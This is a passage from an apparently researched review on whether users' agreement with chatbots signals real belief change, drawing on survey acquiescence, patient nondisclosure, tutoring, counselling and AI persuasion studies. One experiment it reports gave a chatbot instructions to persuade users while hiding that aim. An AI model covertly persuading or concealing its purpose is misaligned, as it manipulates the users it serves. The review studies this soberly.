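| Main occupation | 92% | 78% |

Barari and colleagues attribute the difference to acquiescence. They also found that participants chose "none of the above" less than 5% of the time, while coders applied it to 10% to 40% of answers. Some of the difference may arise because participants knew what they had meant, while coders had only a few typed words to go on. An experiment in which the chatbot deliberately offered some people a wrong category would show how much of the difference is due to acquiescence.

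The participants probably weren't deferring to someone who knew better, because nobody knows better than they do what they meant. Many may have said yes because the category was close enough and correcting it would have taken more effort. A user halfway through a task might accept a chatbot's slightly wrong summary of their opinion for the same reason.

People may feel less need to be courteous to a machine, but also less need to pay attention to it. *AI Telephone Surveying* (2025) describes a trial of an automated telephone interviewer in which a couple of people tried to give the same answer to a series of questions without listening to them in full. The paper suggests that people may do this more readily when no human is listening, but it could not test the idea. If so, replacing a human interviewer with a chatbot could reduce acquiescence caused by courtesy and increase acquiescence caused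 by inattention.

### How far a chat resembles a survey

A chatbot that tells the mother "sugar does not make children hyperactive" is in some ways, though not all, like an interviewer who reads out a statement. Both present one side, and agreeing is the easiest response.

The mother chose the subject and had already stated an opinion. Survey respondents often hear statements about things they have never considered, and acquiescence seems to be strongest when people don't know what to answer. The mother should therefore be less likely than they are to agree automatically. But people also ask chatbots about unfamiliar things, such as a clause in a lease, and then they know little that would help them judge the answer.

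Users can also write what they like, or write nothing, whereas most survey formats press people to choose an answer. Conrad and colleagues' results suggest that an open question draws out more of what people think than a yes/no question does, and most of the WildChat users in Huang's study neither pushed back nor acknowledged a challenge. A user who writes "you're right" without being asked may therefore be more likely to mean it than a respondent who ticks "agree". However, giving people the option not to take a side does not always help. On the better panel in Cruz and colleagues' study, the wording of a statement had its strongest effect when "not sure" was an option.

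Survey statements usually come without an argument, so researchers can treat agreement with both a statement and its reverse as a sign of acquiescence. A chatbot also gives reasons, so some of the agreement in a chat could come from people who found those reasons convincing.

The survey figures don't carry over directly to chat logs. A five-point gap between two survey wordings does not mean that 5% of users agree with a chatbot automatically. The share could be much lower when users volunteer their agreement and much higher when a chatbot asks them to confirm something.

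### When acquiescence cancels out

Acquiescence can distort an estimate of how many people hold a belief without distorting an estimate of how much that belief has changed. In the General Social Survey, the share of people who thought men better suited to politics fell between 1974 and 1982 by 9.3 points on the agree/disagree question and 8.7 points on the forced choice, though the two formats gave very different estimates of the share itself. Schuman and Scott caution that this will not hold for every effect of question wording.

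If acquiescence added six points to everyone's belief ratings, it would cancel out when measuring change. A person whose true rating fell from 80 to 70 would report a fall from 86 to 76, which is still ten points. The bias would not fully cancel if some people said yes regardless of what they believed. If 15% of people did this, a fall in true support from 50% to 40% would appear as a fall from 57.5% to 49%, which is 8.5 points instead of ten.

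People may also become more or less acquiescent between the first rating and the second, perhaps because they are tired. It helps to have a control group that gives both ratings but talks with the chatbot about something unrelated. If the control group's ratings fall by three points and the ratings of people who discussed the belief fall by twelve, the conversation about the belief accounts for the other nine. Several of the chatbot persuasion experiments discussed later use this design. However, it does not remove a demand effect if hearing an argument makes that effect stronger.

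People who count agreements in a chat log usually have no estimate of how many were automatic, so their total includes both sincere and automatic agreements. A company that knew how often users agree automatically could correct the total, but it still would not know which users had changed their minds.

Trends in how often users agree are somewhat safer to interpret than the rate in any one month. If the share of users who write "you're right" rises from one month to the next, a constant tendency to agree automatically cannot explain the rise. But that tendency could change with a new version of the chatbot, or with a change in its users or their questions.

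### A reversed-statement test for chat

Researchers could adapt the survey experiment to measure automatic agreement with a chatbot directly. They would randomly assign people to a chatbot that argues either that sugar makes children hyperactive or that it does not. The two sets of arguments should match in length, tone and apparent quality of evidence. At the end, the chatbot would ask each person whether they agree.

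Suppose half of the participants believe each side beforehand, and afterwards 70% of each group tell the chatbot they agree. The survey formula (70 + 70 − 100) suggests that 40% of people say yes to anything. That estimate is too high if the chatbot also persuaded some people, so researchers need a separate measure of belief. They could ask everyone, away from the chatbot, which of the two statements is more likely to be true. A forced choice works better than an agree/disagree question, which would invite acquiescence again.

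If 60% of each group choose the side that their chatbot argued for, the other 40% do not hold that view. Assuming that everyone who holds it said so, 25% of that 40%, or 10% of the group, agreed without holding it. Asking the same question before the conversation would also let researchers look separately at people who started on the other side, whose concessions are most easily mistaken for belief change.

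The chatbot's closing question may itself prompt people to say yes. Researchers could leave it out for a random half of each group and examine what those people write unprompted. Fewer of them would probably express agreement, but a larger share of those who did might mean it.

Companies could not get the same information from existing logs, because the side a chatbot takes in them is not random. Chatbots normally try to argue for whatever the evidence supports, and users may agree more often with true claims because those claims are better supported. An experiment would have to tell some people something misleading and correct it afterwards, unless it used questions on which the evidence is balanced.

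## Human conversations where the later outcome is known

Survey experiments can show how many people say yes automatically, but not which people do. Researchers in medicine, tutoring and counselling have sometimes been able to check what people said against later evidence, such as what they admitted afterwards, their exam results, or how much they went on drinking. These settings resemble many chatbot conversations because a person is seeking help from a more knowledgeable partner.

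### Disagreement that patients hide

In *Prevalence of and Factors Associated With Patient Nondisclosure of Medically Relevant Information*, Levy, Scherer and colleagues (2018) surveyed two groups of American adults online in 2015. One group was 2,011 people, aged 36 on average, from a website where people do small tasks for pay, and the other was 2,499 people aged 50 or over from a commercial survey panel. Both groups reported whether they had "ever avoided telling a health care provider" any of seven things.

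Disagreement with a provider's recommendation was the most common thing people hid. At some point, 45.7% of the younger group and 31.4% of the older group had hidden it. The second most common was not having understood the provider's instructions, which 31.8% and 24.3% had hidden. Fewer people had hidden an unhealthy diet (24.5% and 20.3%) or taking someone else's prescription medicine (13.9% and 8.8%), although everyone receives recommendations and only some people take other people's medicines.

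People who had hidden something could tick as many reasons as they liked. Levy and colleagues combined the reasons across all seven items, so their figures do not describe hidden disagreement alone. The most common reason was not wanting to be judged or lectured, but the survey didn't offer that reason to people who had hidden disagreement or confusion. The younger group cited embarrassment 60.9% of the time, not wanting to seem a difficult patient 50.8%, not wanting to take up more of the provider's time 45.2%, not thinking it mattered 38.6%, and wanting the provider to like them 20.6%. The older group chose each of these less often, in the same order. Several of these reasons are the worries about face that politeness theory describes.

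The question covers a lifetime of appointments, so the figures are hard to apply to any one of them. AJMC's *Most patients have held back the truth from doctors, JAMA results show* reports a commentary by Elstein, who warned that the word "ever" could overstate the problem. If every patient hid a disagreement at 2% of appointments, about 45% of them would have done so at least once after 30 appointments. However, Levy and colleagues suspect that people understated how much they hide. Fewer people in the older group reported hiding something, even though they had had more years in which to do so, so forgetting may also have lowered the figures.

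To judge how reliably a patient's "okay" signals agreement, a doctor would need to know what share of patients who disagree keep quiet. The survey did not measure how often people disagreed and said so. It also did not record what people said instead of disagreeing. Presumably some nodded or said "okay", and others let the recommendation pass. The findings do show that hidden disagreement is an ordinary experience, even when the subject is the person's own health and keeping quiet could lead to the wrong treatment.

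### "Do you understand?"

Tutors often ask students whether they understand and move on when the answer is yes. In *Inferring What the Student Knows in One-to-One Tutoring*, Person, Graesser and colleagues (1994) examined how much a tutor can learn from that answer. They arranged two tutoring sessions with a graduate student for each of 27 undergraduates on a research methods course, on difficult topics such as graphs and statistical interactions. They could transcribe 44 of the 54 sessions.

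Questions such as "Do you understand?" made up 35% of the tutors' questions. Students said yes to 57% of them, said no to 7%, and didn't answer the rest. Person and colleagues calculated how these replies correlated with the students' marks. A correlation of 0 means two things are unrelated, and 1 or −1 means one predicts the other perfectly.

| What students did more often | Exam score | Final grade |
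|---|---|---|
| Said yes, they understood | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Said no, they did not | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| Answered questions on the material completely | 0.32 | 0.43 |
| Answered wrongly, vaguely or not at all | −0.52 | −0.49 |

Students who said yes more often did no better in the exam, while those who said no more often did better. The best predictor of their exam results was how well they answered questions about the material.

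Person and colleagues suggest that stronger students say no more often because they are better at noticing what they have not understood. Michelene Chi and colleagues saw the same pattern in 1989 among students working through physics problems. Someone who is thoroughly lost may not know enough to see where the explanation stopped making sense. But students with a B or C in the exams said yes most often, just over 60% of the time, compared with 52% for those below a C and 46% for those with an A. This pattern was only marginally significant and could easily be chance in a group this small.

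A student who wrongly claims to understand may be trying to be polite, since saying no can imply that the tutor explained badly. But the student may also sincerely think they understand, which is easy to overlook in a chat. The mother who asked about sugar might write "that makes sense" and mean it, while believing that the trials compared parties with cake and parties without. Asking whether she understood would not reveal this mistake, but asking her what the parents in the trials did not know would. Even a correct answer would show only that she had followed the argument.

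The study had only 27 students, so the true correlation between saying yes and exam scores could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.4, and a modest link remains possible. The exams also covered the whole course, and only a tenth of the questions contained material from the tutoring sessions. The correlations therefore show whether students who say yes are stronger students in general. A weak student may have understood an easy explanation and said yes accurately. A more direct test would ask the student a question on the same point straight after each yes.

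### Change talk and sustain talk

The most evidence comes from counselling. In motivational interviewing, a counsellor asks open questions and reflects the client's words back, so that the client rather than the counsellor makes the case for a change such as giving up drinking. Its theory draws partly on Bem's idea that people infer their attitudes from what they hear themselves say.

Researchers record the sessions and code what clients say. Change talk is any statement in favour of changing the behaviour, and sustain talk is any statement in favour of continuing it. Coders also sort statements by kind. *Impact of Computer-Mediated Versus Face-to-Face Motivational-Type Interviews on Participants' Language* lists the kinds in Paul Amrhein's system as desire, ability, reasons, need, readiness and commitment. "I want to cut back on using marijuana" expresses desire, and "I swear I will never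 use marijuana" expresses commitment. "I'm going to lose my kids" counts as a reason for change, though it mentions neither the drug nor any plan. Coders then rate the strength of each statement from +5 to −5, with positive scores for those that favour change. "I suppose I could try" would presumably score well below a solemn promise.

Change talk differs from expressed agreement in a chat because it concerns what a person will do, and a client can fully believe that drinking is dangerous and still keep drinking. An important similarity is that the speaker can easily tell which response would be welcome.

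Amrhein, Miller and colleagues (2003), in *Client commitment language during motivational interviewing predicts drug use outcomes*, coded videotaped interviews with 84 drug users and followed their drug use for a year. They sorted the clients into three groups by the share of days on which they used no drugs:

- maintainers, who were mostly abstinent both before the interview and afterwards
- changers, who were seldom abstinent before it and mostly abstinent afterwards
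- stragglers, who were seldom abstinent before it and improved little or only moderately

The strength of clients' commitment during the interview followed a different pattern in each group. Commitment late in the session was especially informative about how clients were doing twelve months later. This grouping also separates clients who changed from those who had little left to change, which researchers can't do by looking only at drug use at the end.

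Later studies mostly counted statements without rating their strength. *A Meta-Analysis of Motivational Interviewing Process* (Magill, Apodaca and colleagues, 2018) combined 36 of these studies, with 3,025 participants, most of whom had alcohol or drug problems. The amount of change talk in a session had practically no correlation with later behaviour (−0.01). Clients who used more sustain talk, or arguments for carrying on as before, did worse (a correlation of 0.19). A higher share of change talk among all statements for and against change was associated with less risky behaviour (−0.16).

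These effects are small. If both measures follow a normal distribution, a correlation of 0.19 means that a client with more sustain talk than average has about a 56% chance of a worse-than-average outcome, instead of 50%. That may help a researcher who compares hundreds of sessions, but it would be of little use to a counsellor deciding which client to worry about.

Counsellors may have made change talk less informative by drawing it out. The more they used the techniques that the method recommends, the more change talk they heard (a correlation of 0.55), so the amount reflects the counsellor as well as the client. But those techniques also went with more sustain talk (0.40), which still predicted outcomes. Longer sessions contain more of all three, which partly explains both correlations. Perhaps sustain talk remained informative because clients have little reason to exaggerate it, since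 an alcohol counsellor doesn't want to hear that they enjoy drinking.

Sustain talk may also reflect where clients started more than whether they changed. Magill and colleagues pooled mostly raw correlations, which do not adjust for how much people drank before the session. A long habit might lead a heavy drinker both to defend drinking at length and to drink heavily the following month, whether the session changed that person a little or not at all.

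### Weak and strong commitments

A specific commitment might be stronger evidence than "you're right." Saying "I'll stop blaming the cake" commits the mother to more than "fair point" does, and she would look more foolish if she went back on it. Amrhein and colleagues' results support the idea that strong commitments are informative, but later research supports it less than one might expect.

Magill, Bernstein and colleagues (2018), in *Do what you say and say what you are going to do*, examined different kinds of client statements separately, using 13 studies with 1,556 people. Neither how often clients committed to change nor how often they mentioned steps they were taking predicted their later drinking, drug use or gambling. Among statements against change, reasons for carrying on had the strongest correlation with worse outcomes (0.155), while commitments to carry on did not significantly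 predict outcomes.

This analysis counted statements without rating their strength, so it does not directly contradict Amrhein and colleagues. In a count, a client who says "I'll try" six times scores higher than one who says "I'm pouring it all away tonight" once. Strong commitments, if rare, would also have little influence on a total made up mainly of weak ones. Applying this to chat logs would require rating how firmly users commit themselves, as Amrhein's coders did, because a simple search for phrases such as "I will" would lose that information.

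A commitment can also be strong without containing a specific plan, as in "I swear I will never use marijuana", or mild but very specific, as in "I'll ask my sister to keep my bank card on Fridays". The studies described here rated strength or counted kinds of statement, and did not test separately whether detail makes a commitment more believable.

In the tutoring results, students' claims to understand barely predicted their marks, while their answers to questions about the material predicted them fairly well. This suggests that a user who explains in their own words why the birthday party misled them gives stronger evidence of belief change than one who writes "I completely agree". A correct explanation is harder to produce by accident or out of habit.

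### Resistance and the course of a session

Resistance was more informative than agreement in both tutoring and counselling. Researchers learned more about a student from "No, I don't understand" than from "yes", and more about a client from sustain talk (arguments against change) than from change talk (arguments for it). Other counselling research is broadly consistent with this. *Temporal pathways of change in two randomized controlled trials*, which analyses treatment trials for depression and harmful drinking in Goa, India, found that for drinking, it mattered more that clients argued less against change than that they argued more for it. It suggests that change talk may matter only under certain conditions, such as when counsellors are experienced and alcohol problems are severe.

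*Mechanisms of Action of Brief Alcohol Interventions Remain Largely Unknown* describes a smaller study in which Baer and colleagues analysed 54 recorded sessions with homeless adolescents who used alcohol or drugs and had not asked for treatment. The adolescents' statements that they did not want to change, or could not, came up only about once every eight minutes but strongly predicted less abstinence one and three months later. Commitment language did not predict outcomes, although giving reasons for change was associated with a larger drop in use after one month.

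A plausible explanation is that agreeing is easier than objecting, so fewer people object without meaning it. But many patients in Levy and colleagues' surveys had disagreed and never said so, so the absence of an objection is poor evidence of agreement, even though an objection may be good evidence of disagreement. Objections can also be rare. For example, students said no to only 7% of the tutors' questions. A measure based on objections would therefore reveal very little about users who don't object.

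It is less clear how much the order of remarks matters. Amrhein and colleagues' results suggest that commitment late in the session matters, which fits the idea that a good interview moves people from doubt to decision. The Goa paper also cites psychotherapy research in which resistance in the early sessions was the better predictor. Both could be right, since early resistance may show how hard it will be to change a person's mind, and late commitment may show whether it has changed.

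Most of the studies in the two meta-analyses used totals for a whole session, which ignore the order of statements. A user who objects three times and then concedes three times has the same totals as one who does the reverse, though only the first seems to have ended up persuaded. The share of change talk reflects both agreements and objections, unlike a simple count of agreements, but it predicted outcomes no better than the amount of sustain talk alone.

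### From counsellors and tutors to chatbots

In many chatbot conversations, as in tutoring, one party knows more than the other, and this can come with deference. Sincere misunderstanding is the problem that applies most fully to chatbots, because it doesn't depend on who is listening. A person who has misread an explanation will tell a tutor or a chatbot that it makes sense.

Chatbots also help users, which can make objecting feel ungracious or beside the point. A user who wants a letter finished may accept a doubtful claim in the second paragraph because the rest is useful. Counsellors learn to avoid warnings, confrontation and unsolicited advice. In Magill and colleagues' analysis of 36 studies, these were associated with more sustain talk but not with less change talk. If users react to chatbots the same way, a preachy chatbot could provoke more pushback without reducing the number of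 agreements, and a company that counted only agreements would miss the pushback.

The fear of offending somebody should matter less with a chatbot. No other patients are waiting, and users probably care less about seeming difficult. Elstein thought that an impersonal questionnaire might help patients disclose what they hide from doctors, which fits Lucas and colleagues' results with a virtual interviewer. But users may hide just as much disagreement out of indifference. Someone who disagrees with a chatbot about sugar can close the window, and has less reason to object than a patient who risks taking the wrong medicine by keeping quiet.

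Most chatbots also don't schedule a follow-up conversation. A client who promises a counsellor to stop drinking may expect to be asked about it at the next appointment, which could discourage empty promises and help the client keep sincere ones. Promises to a chatbot lack that pressure, so Amrhein and colleagues' findings may not apply to them. People who talk to the same companion chatbot every evening are a partial exception.

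The counselling sessions lasted 42 minutes on average, long enough for a client to argue, waver and reach a decision. Many chatbot conversations consist of a question, an answer and perhaps a thank-you. Researchers could compare early objections with later commitments only in longer conversations, and the people who have those may differ from those who leave after one reply.

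## Chatbot experiments that measure belief outside the conversation

Experiments on AI persuasion measure belief more directly than students' exam marks or clients' drinking do, by asking people to rate their belief on a survey page before and after they talk with a chatbot. The ratings often change a lot, and a wish to please the researchers probably explains only part of the change. But these experiments provide little evidence on whether the people who told the chatbot "good point" were the ones whose ratings changed.

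### Two ratings and a control conversation

In the standard design, participants rate a belief, talk with a chatbot that argues against it, and rate it again. A randomly chosen control group gives the same two ratings but talks with a chatbot about something unrelated.

Each person rates their belief before and after the conversation, because the second rating alone doesn't show whether the belief changed. If someone gives a rating of 40 afterward, the chatbot may have brought them down from 80, or they may have been at 40 all along.

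The control group shows how far ratings would have moved anyway. People rarely give exactly the same answer twice, and Costello and colleagues kept only participants who first rated their belief in a conspiracy theory at 50 or above. A person who usually feels about 50 would have qualified on a day when they answered 58 but not on a day when they answered 42. The sample therefore included too many people whose first answer was higher than usual for them. Their average would tend to fall the second time even if nobody had changed their mind, an effect called regression to the mean.

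Costello and colleagues ran two studies. Study 1 compared eight versions of the experiment in 1,290 participants, using GPT-4. Study 2 had 903 participants, used the newer GPT-5.2, and added a control group that talked about firefighters, the American medical system, or cats and dogs. In Study 2, average belief fell by 14.6 points, from 80.5 to 65.9, among people who had the standard conversation about their theory, and by 1.4 points in the control group. Regression to the mean and any other drift therefore explain only about a tenth of the fall.

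Participants who leave early can also distort the result. If people the chatbot fails to persuade get annoyed and quit before the second rating, those who remain will look more persuaded than the whole group was. In Study 2, 5.1% of people in the standard conversation left early, compared with 2.4% of the control group. When Costello and colleagues counted everyone who left as unchanged, the difference between the two groups was still 12.5 points.

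Most participants did not switch sides. Among those who began above 50, 16.5% of participants in the standard conversation in Study 1 and 23.1% in Study 2 ended below 50. Only 1.5% of the control group did so, which suggests that the conversation caused nearly all of the switches in Study 2.

### A concession about the evidence

Participants may also have lowered their ratings without changing their overall belief much. In the standard procedure, the statement they rated often included the evidence they had cited, so they could have lowered their rating only because they doubted that evidence.

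To test for this, Costello and colleagues told the language model to leave the evidence out of the statements it wrote for 164 people in Study 1. The conversation stayed the same.

Belief fell by 13.3 points in the version without the evidence, compared with 10.9 points in the standard version. This difference could easily be chance, but the results make it unlikely that removing the evidence reduced the fall by more than about 1.6 points. If most of the fall had come from narrow concessions about evidence, removing the evidence should have made it much smaller, so such concessions seem to explain little of the change.

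Costello and colleagues also checked whether describing the evidence had affected the first rating. Writing out the reasons for a theory might briefly make people more confident in it, or might expose gaps in what they know. So another group rated their theory before describing their evidence. Their first ratings were similar to those in the standard version, and their belief fell by 10.3 points.

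These tests leave open the smaller possibility that a person gives up the theory in the rated sentence but adopts a similar one, for example by deciding that the Mafia, rather than the CIA, killed President Kennedy. A single rating would then show a large drop in belief even though the person still believed in a conspiracy.

### Pleasing the researcher

A control conversation does not rule out demand effects. People who argue with a chatbot about the moon landing and then see the same slider again can easily guess which way the researchers hope it will move, whereas a control conversation about cats gives people no such clue.

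Study 1 included several variations that help to test this explanation:

| Version of the experiment | Average fall in belief |
|---|---|
| Standard conversation | 10.9 |
| Participants know that the AI will try to change their mind | 9.1 |
| Participants expect a debate | 11.9 |
| The AI aims to inform, not to persuade | 11.6 |
| The AI keeps its answers short | 13.8 |
| The AI uses no facts or reasoning | 3.8 |

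If people lowered their ratings to please the researchers, telling them the aim of the conversation should have made the drop larger. It was slightly smaller, though the difference could be chance. This is weak evidence against a demand effect. Most people in the standard conversation may have worked out the aim once the AI began to contradict them, in which case announcing it added little information.

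The version without facts is a better test. Participants read the same introduction as in the standard version. The AI still tried to persuade them and was told to make clear that it thought the theory was false, but it relied on stories, analogies and emotional appeals. Participants who wanted to please the researchers, or who simply took the AI's word for it, had as much reason to lower their ratings as in the standard version. Yet belief fell by only 3.8 points, and some of that was probably the drift seen in Study 2's control group. By this measure, pleasing the researchers and deferring to the AI's opinion alone together explain at most about a third of the fall in the standard version.

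This test may not rule out a subtler demand effect. A participant who cannot rebut a long list of facts may feel that a fair-minded person ought to move the slider, and move it without feeling any less sure. Participants in the version without facts would have felt less of this pressure.

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) found a much larger effect of disclosure. In the experiment, 1,500 British adults talked with a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies on behalf of a campaign. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points among people who saw no notice and by 13.1 points among those who saw a label identifying the chatbot as AI. It rose by only 6.3 points in a third group, who also saw the chatbot's actual instructions to persuade them and hide that aim.

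A simple wish to please would have raised this third group's ratings. The disclosure made people more aware that someone had tried to persuade them. They also silently argued back more and found the conversation more manipulative, so the chatbot may really have persuaded them less. But some may have changed their minds as much as everyone else and been unwilling to admit it after learning about the hidden aim. Others may have guessed that the researchers expected the warning to work and answered accordingly. A rating can therefore understate a change in belief as well as overstate it.

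The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Costello and colleagues added one sentence to the introduction, while Rauchfleisch and Jungherr showed people that the chatbot had been instructed to deceive them. Costello and colleagues' Study 1 was also too small to rule out a sizeable effect. Its results are compatible with disclosure reducing the standard fall in belief by up to about 56%, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found a reduction of about half.

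The same caution applies to the other versions that seemed to make no difference. Each comparison had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about six or seven points, which is more than half of the standard effect, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. Costello and colleagues can fairly say that a large effect does not require a friendly tone or long answers, but these features may still add to it.

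### Trusting the machine

Participants may also have lowered their ratings because they assumed that the AI knew better. In every version of Study 1, the introduction told people to remember that the AI was "neutral and non-judgmental", including the versions in which they learned that it would try to change their minds or debate with them. Neither of those two versions, therefore, fully removed the impression that the AI was impartial.

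Costello and colleagues combined Study 2 with two of their earlier experiments (2,594 people in total) to examine the role of trust. Before the conversation, participants rated how much they generally trusted AI technologies such as ChatGPT. Compared with the control groups, the conversation lowered belief by 10.7 points among people with fairly low trust and by 17.4 points among those with fairly high trust (one standard deviation below and above the average). Trust seems to increase the effect, but people with little trust still change their ratings considerably. Costello and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people who thought they were talking with a human expert changed their beliefs about as much as those who knew they were talking with an AI.

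This evidence weakens the idea that people defer to a machine just because it is a machine. Deference to apparent expertise is harder to exclude. The AI claimed, for example, that according to a US government institute, the steel in the collapsed World Trade Center towers had reached up to 1,000°C. Hardly anyone can check that during a survey, so a participant who accepts it may be responding to the evidence or to the AI's apparent expertise. The version without facts can't separate these explanations because it removed both.

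A change that comes from this kind of deference can still be real, since people can sincerely believe something on trust. But the new belief could be easier to reverse if another confident speaker disagrees.

### What remains after months

Ratings taken minutes after a conversation do not show whether any change lasted. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), British adults rated their agreement with political statements before and after a chatbot tried to persuade them. The researchers measured the effect against a control group that had no persuasive conversation. When they contacted participants again a month after the conversations with GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the immediate effect remained.

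A later study with a longer follow-up found a smaller lasting effect. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people discussed British policy issues with either an AI or a human persuader, without being told which. The human persuaders included professional canvassers and champion debaters. Five to ten months later, 2,782 participants rated their attitudes again. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (plausible range 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The researchers had not registered this follow-up in advance.

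Such a decline has two possible explanations. One is that the rating taken just after the conversation exaggerated the change. Suppose the mother rates her belief about sugar at 80 before the conversation, 30 just after it and 65 some months later. Her belief may never have dropped to 30. She may have given that rating because she felt she ought to give the chatbot credit, or because its last message was so fresh that she answered from its point of view. In that case, 65 is close to what she believed all along.

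Or her belief may really have dropped to 30 and then drifted back. She might have forgotten how the trials worked, seen another group of children run wild after cake, and heard her sister blame the icing. In that case, her first rating after the conversation was accurate, but the belief did not last.

Hackenburg and colleagues argue in the 2026 study that inattention or a wish to tell researchers what they want to hear cannot easily explain effects that last for months. This is a good argument about the 1.9 points that lasted, but the other 11 points could have disappeared for either reason.

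A wish to please should mostly disappear as soon as the conversation ends, so any agreement it produced should decline little after the first follow-up. Forgetting can continue for months. Roughly 40% of the effect remained after one month in the 2025 study and about 15% after a median of ten months in the 2026 study, which looks more like gradual forgetting. The comparison is loose because the studies used different models and issues. Follow-ups after a day and a week would help, though a steep early drop would fit either explanation, since people also forget most quickly at first.

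A general demand effect cannot easily explain why the AI moved people 5.6 points further than the human persuaders did. Both groups of listeners used the same sliders in the same survey and had similar reasons to please the researchers, so such an effect should have raised their ratings by about the same amount. Months later, the AI was still 1.5 points ahead.

Changes in beliefs about conspiracies seem to last longer. Costello and colleagues report that in their original experiments, published in 2024, the fall in belief was largely unchanged after two months. Participants in those experiments also rated their belief on a slider before and after a conversation, so if such ratings mostly reflected a wish to please, the fall should have faded there too. People may retain an answer to a specific factual claim more easily than a new attitude towards a policy, because they will hear others argue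 about the policy again. Some participants may have remembered and repeated their earlier rating to be consistent, but that seems unlikely to explain a result two months later.

Real change that later faded seems the better explanation for most of the decline in political attitudes, with demand effects responsible for an unknown smaller share. The difference hardly matters for predicting what users will believe next year, because the rating taken straight after the conversation is far too high either way. It matters more for judging whether a user who typed "you're right" meant it at the time.

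### People's own accounts of being persuaded

Someone who says "You've changed my mind" is judging how their own belief has changed. That judgement can be wrong even when sincere, because it requires them to remember what they thought before.

In *Games That Teach, Chats That Convince* (Alavi, Wang and colleagues, 2026), 43 people learned about recycling or public transport from an essay, a chatbot or a text-based game. All three presented the same five arguments and facts. Afterwards, participants said whether the topic had become more important to them, less important, or neither. Of those who used the chatbot, 79% said it had become more important, compared with 29% of those who read the essay and 14% of those who played the game. Nobody said it had become less important.

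The researchers asked participants to rate the topic's importance before the session but not after it, so the 79% is the share of participants who felt they had changed. Many already recycled or used public transport often, and some said the session had reinforced what they thought. Someone who enjoyed the conversation might report that the topic now mattered more, yet still give it the same rating as before.

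Participants in the same study took a quiz with five scored questions a day later, so how much they felt they had learned could be compared with how they scored. Those who played the game rated their learning lower than those who read the essay (3.3 against 4.1 on a five-point scale) but answered slightly more questions correctly (2.6 against 2.1). The differences in quiz scores were not statistically significant, so this is only weak evidence that people misjudge how much they have learned.

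Sasaki and Inaba (2025), in *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow*, came closer to measuring what people meant by their replies. They had 480 people in Japan talk with a chatbot that encouraged healthy eating. In three of the four versions, a second chatbot called Yuu joined as a fellow listener and began by raising doubts. In two of these versions, Yuu switched to agreeing at the third exchange, and in the other it kept disagreeing to the end. After the conversation, participants reread their own messages and rated, on a five-point scale, whether they had accepted the persuasion when writing each one.

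Acceptance rose sharply at the third exchange when Yuu gave in, but not when it held out. Participants also used more reserved phrases such as "perhaps" when Yuu held out, and more phrases such as "I think I want to" in the other versions. The persuading chatbot had the same task throughout, so a user's words of agreement can depend on who else in the conversation has just agreed.

Attitudes followed a similar but not identical pattern. In both versions where Yuu gave in, people's acceptance jumped at the same point, and they rated the persuading chatbot about equally persuasive. Yet attitudes changed more, by 0.4 points on a five-point scale, when people had a friendly chat with Yuu first. Two groups can therefore report being persuaded to a similar degree but differ in how much their attitudes change.

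The measure of attitude change is flawed, however. Before the conversation, participants reported how often they ate three meals a day or whether they paid attention to nutrition. Afterwards, they reported how often they would like to eat three meals a day or whether they would like to pay attention to nutrition in future. Someone who had always wanted to eat better would appear to have changed. Comparisons between the groups are still informative because everyone answered the same questions, but the size of the change is not. Sasaki and Inaba's main analyses also compare groups, and do not show whether the people who accepted more were the ones whose attitudes changed.

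A conversation can also end in agreement because the chatbot has changed its position. In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (Jiang, Guo and colleagues, 2025), 266 people each considered one of 50 controversial topics, such as whether schools should encourage parents to track their children by GPS. Some read a fixed statement, and the others debated with a chatbot that took a position. People's opinions barely changed, but the chatbot's position moved considerably towards theirs. A user who writes "exactly" near the end of such a debate may be agreeing with an opinion they already held and the chatbot has since adopted.

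Jiang and colleagues asked participants to rate and explain their opinion before and after the debate, and then to say how much they thought it had changed and why. This lets researchers compare each person's own account with the measured change. More experiments could do this, since it adds only a question or two.

Costello and colleagues made a partial check of this kind in Study 1. After the second rating, the researchers asked people whose belief had fallen what they had found persuasive, and asked everyone else why they had not been persuaded. In the first group, 15.1% mentioned at least one criticism of the AI. In the second, 11.2% mentioned something positive. Among people whose belief had fallen by 20 points or less, 22% criticized the AI, compared with 6% of those whose belief had fallen by more.

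Most of these mixed answers praised the AI with a reservation, or were complaints from people whose ratings had changed only a little. But some people whose ratings had dropped slightly denied that the AI had persuaded them, and some whose ratings had not changed said it was persuasive. Others said they had agreed with the AI all along, even though it had argued against their view.

People's explanations therefore mostly matched their ratings, especially when their belief changed a lot. The method probably made the match look closer than it was. Each question was worded as if the person had or had not found the AI persuasive, so people had to contradict it to give a different account. The language model that sorted the answers was also given the question each person had received and whether their belief had fallen.

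### The comparison that is usually missing

These experiments usually don't report the link between what a participant wrote in the chat and how that participant's rating changed. The researchers have both the transcripts and the ratings, but they mainly want to know which chatbot, prompt or kind of persuader moves people most. They can find that out by comparing group averages, without looking at what any individual user said.

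Data from Study 2 can illustrate the missing comparison. Of the 324 people in the standard conversation who began above the midpoint, 75 ended below it and 249 did not. Suppose that 40 of the 75 and 50 of the 249 had made a concession in the chat (both counts are invented). Then 53% of those who switched sides would have conceded something, compared with 20% of those who did not, a likelihood ratio of about 2.7. Of the 90 people who made a concession, 40 would have switched sides.

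The answer would depend on what counts as a change. If researchers counted only people who switched sides, they would miss large falls in belief ratings that stopped above the midpoint. If they counted every fall, they would include many people who just placed the slider a little differently the second time. They would do better to report how often people concede at several sizes of change, and to use the control group to estimate how many falls of each size happen by chance.

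Study 2 also shows that belief ratings can change when people have no chance to express agreement. Instead of having a conversation, one group read a single message that the AI had written in response to their reasons for believing the theory, then rated their belief again. Their belief fell by 11.8 points, compared with 14.6 in the full conversation. A measure based on expressed agreement would have missed this change.

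Even if an experiment measures the link between expressed agreement and belief change well, the result might not apply to ordinary chat logs. Participants in these experiments usually have to send a minimum number of messages before they can continue, so some may type "ok, that makes sense" just to reach the next page. Ordinary users can leave whenever they like, so those who stay and concede may mean it more often than paid participants do.

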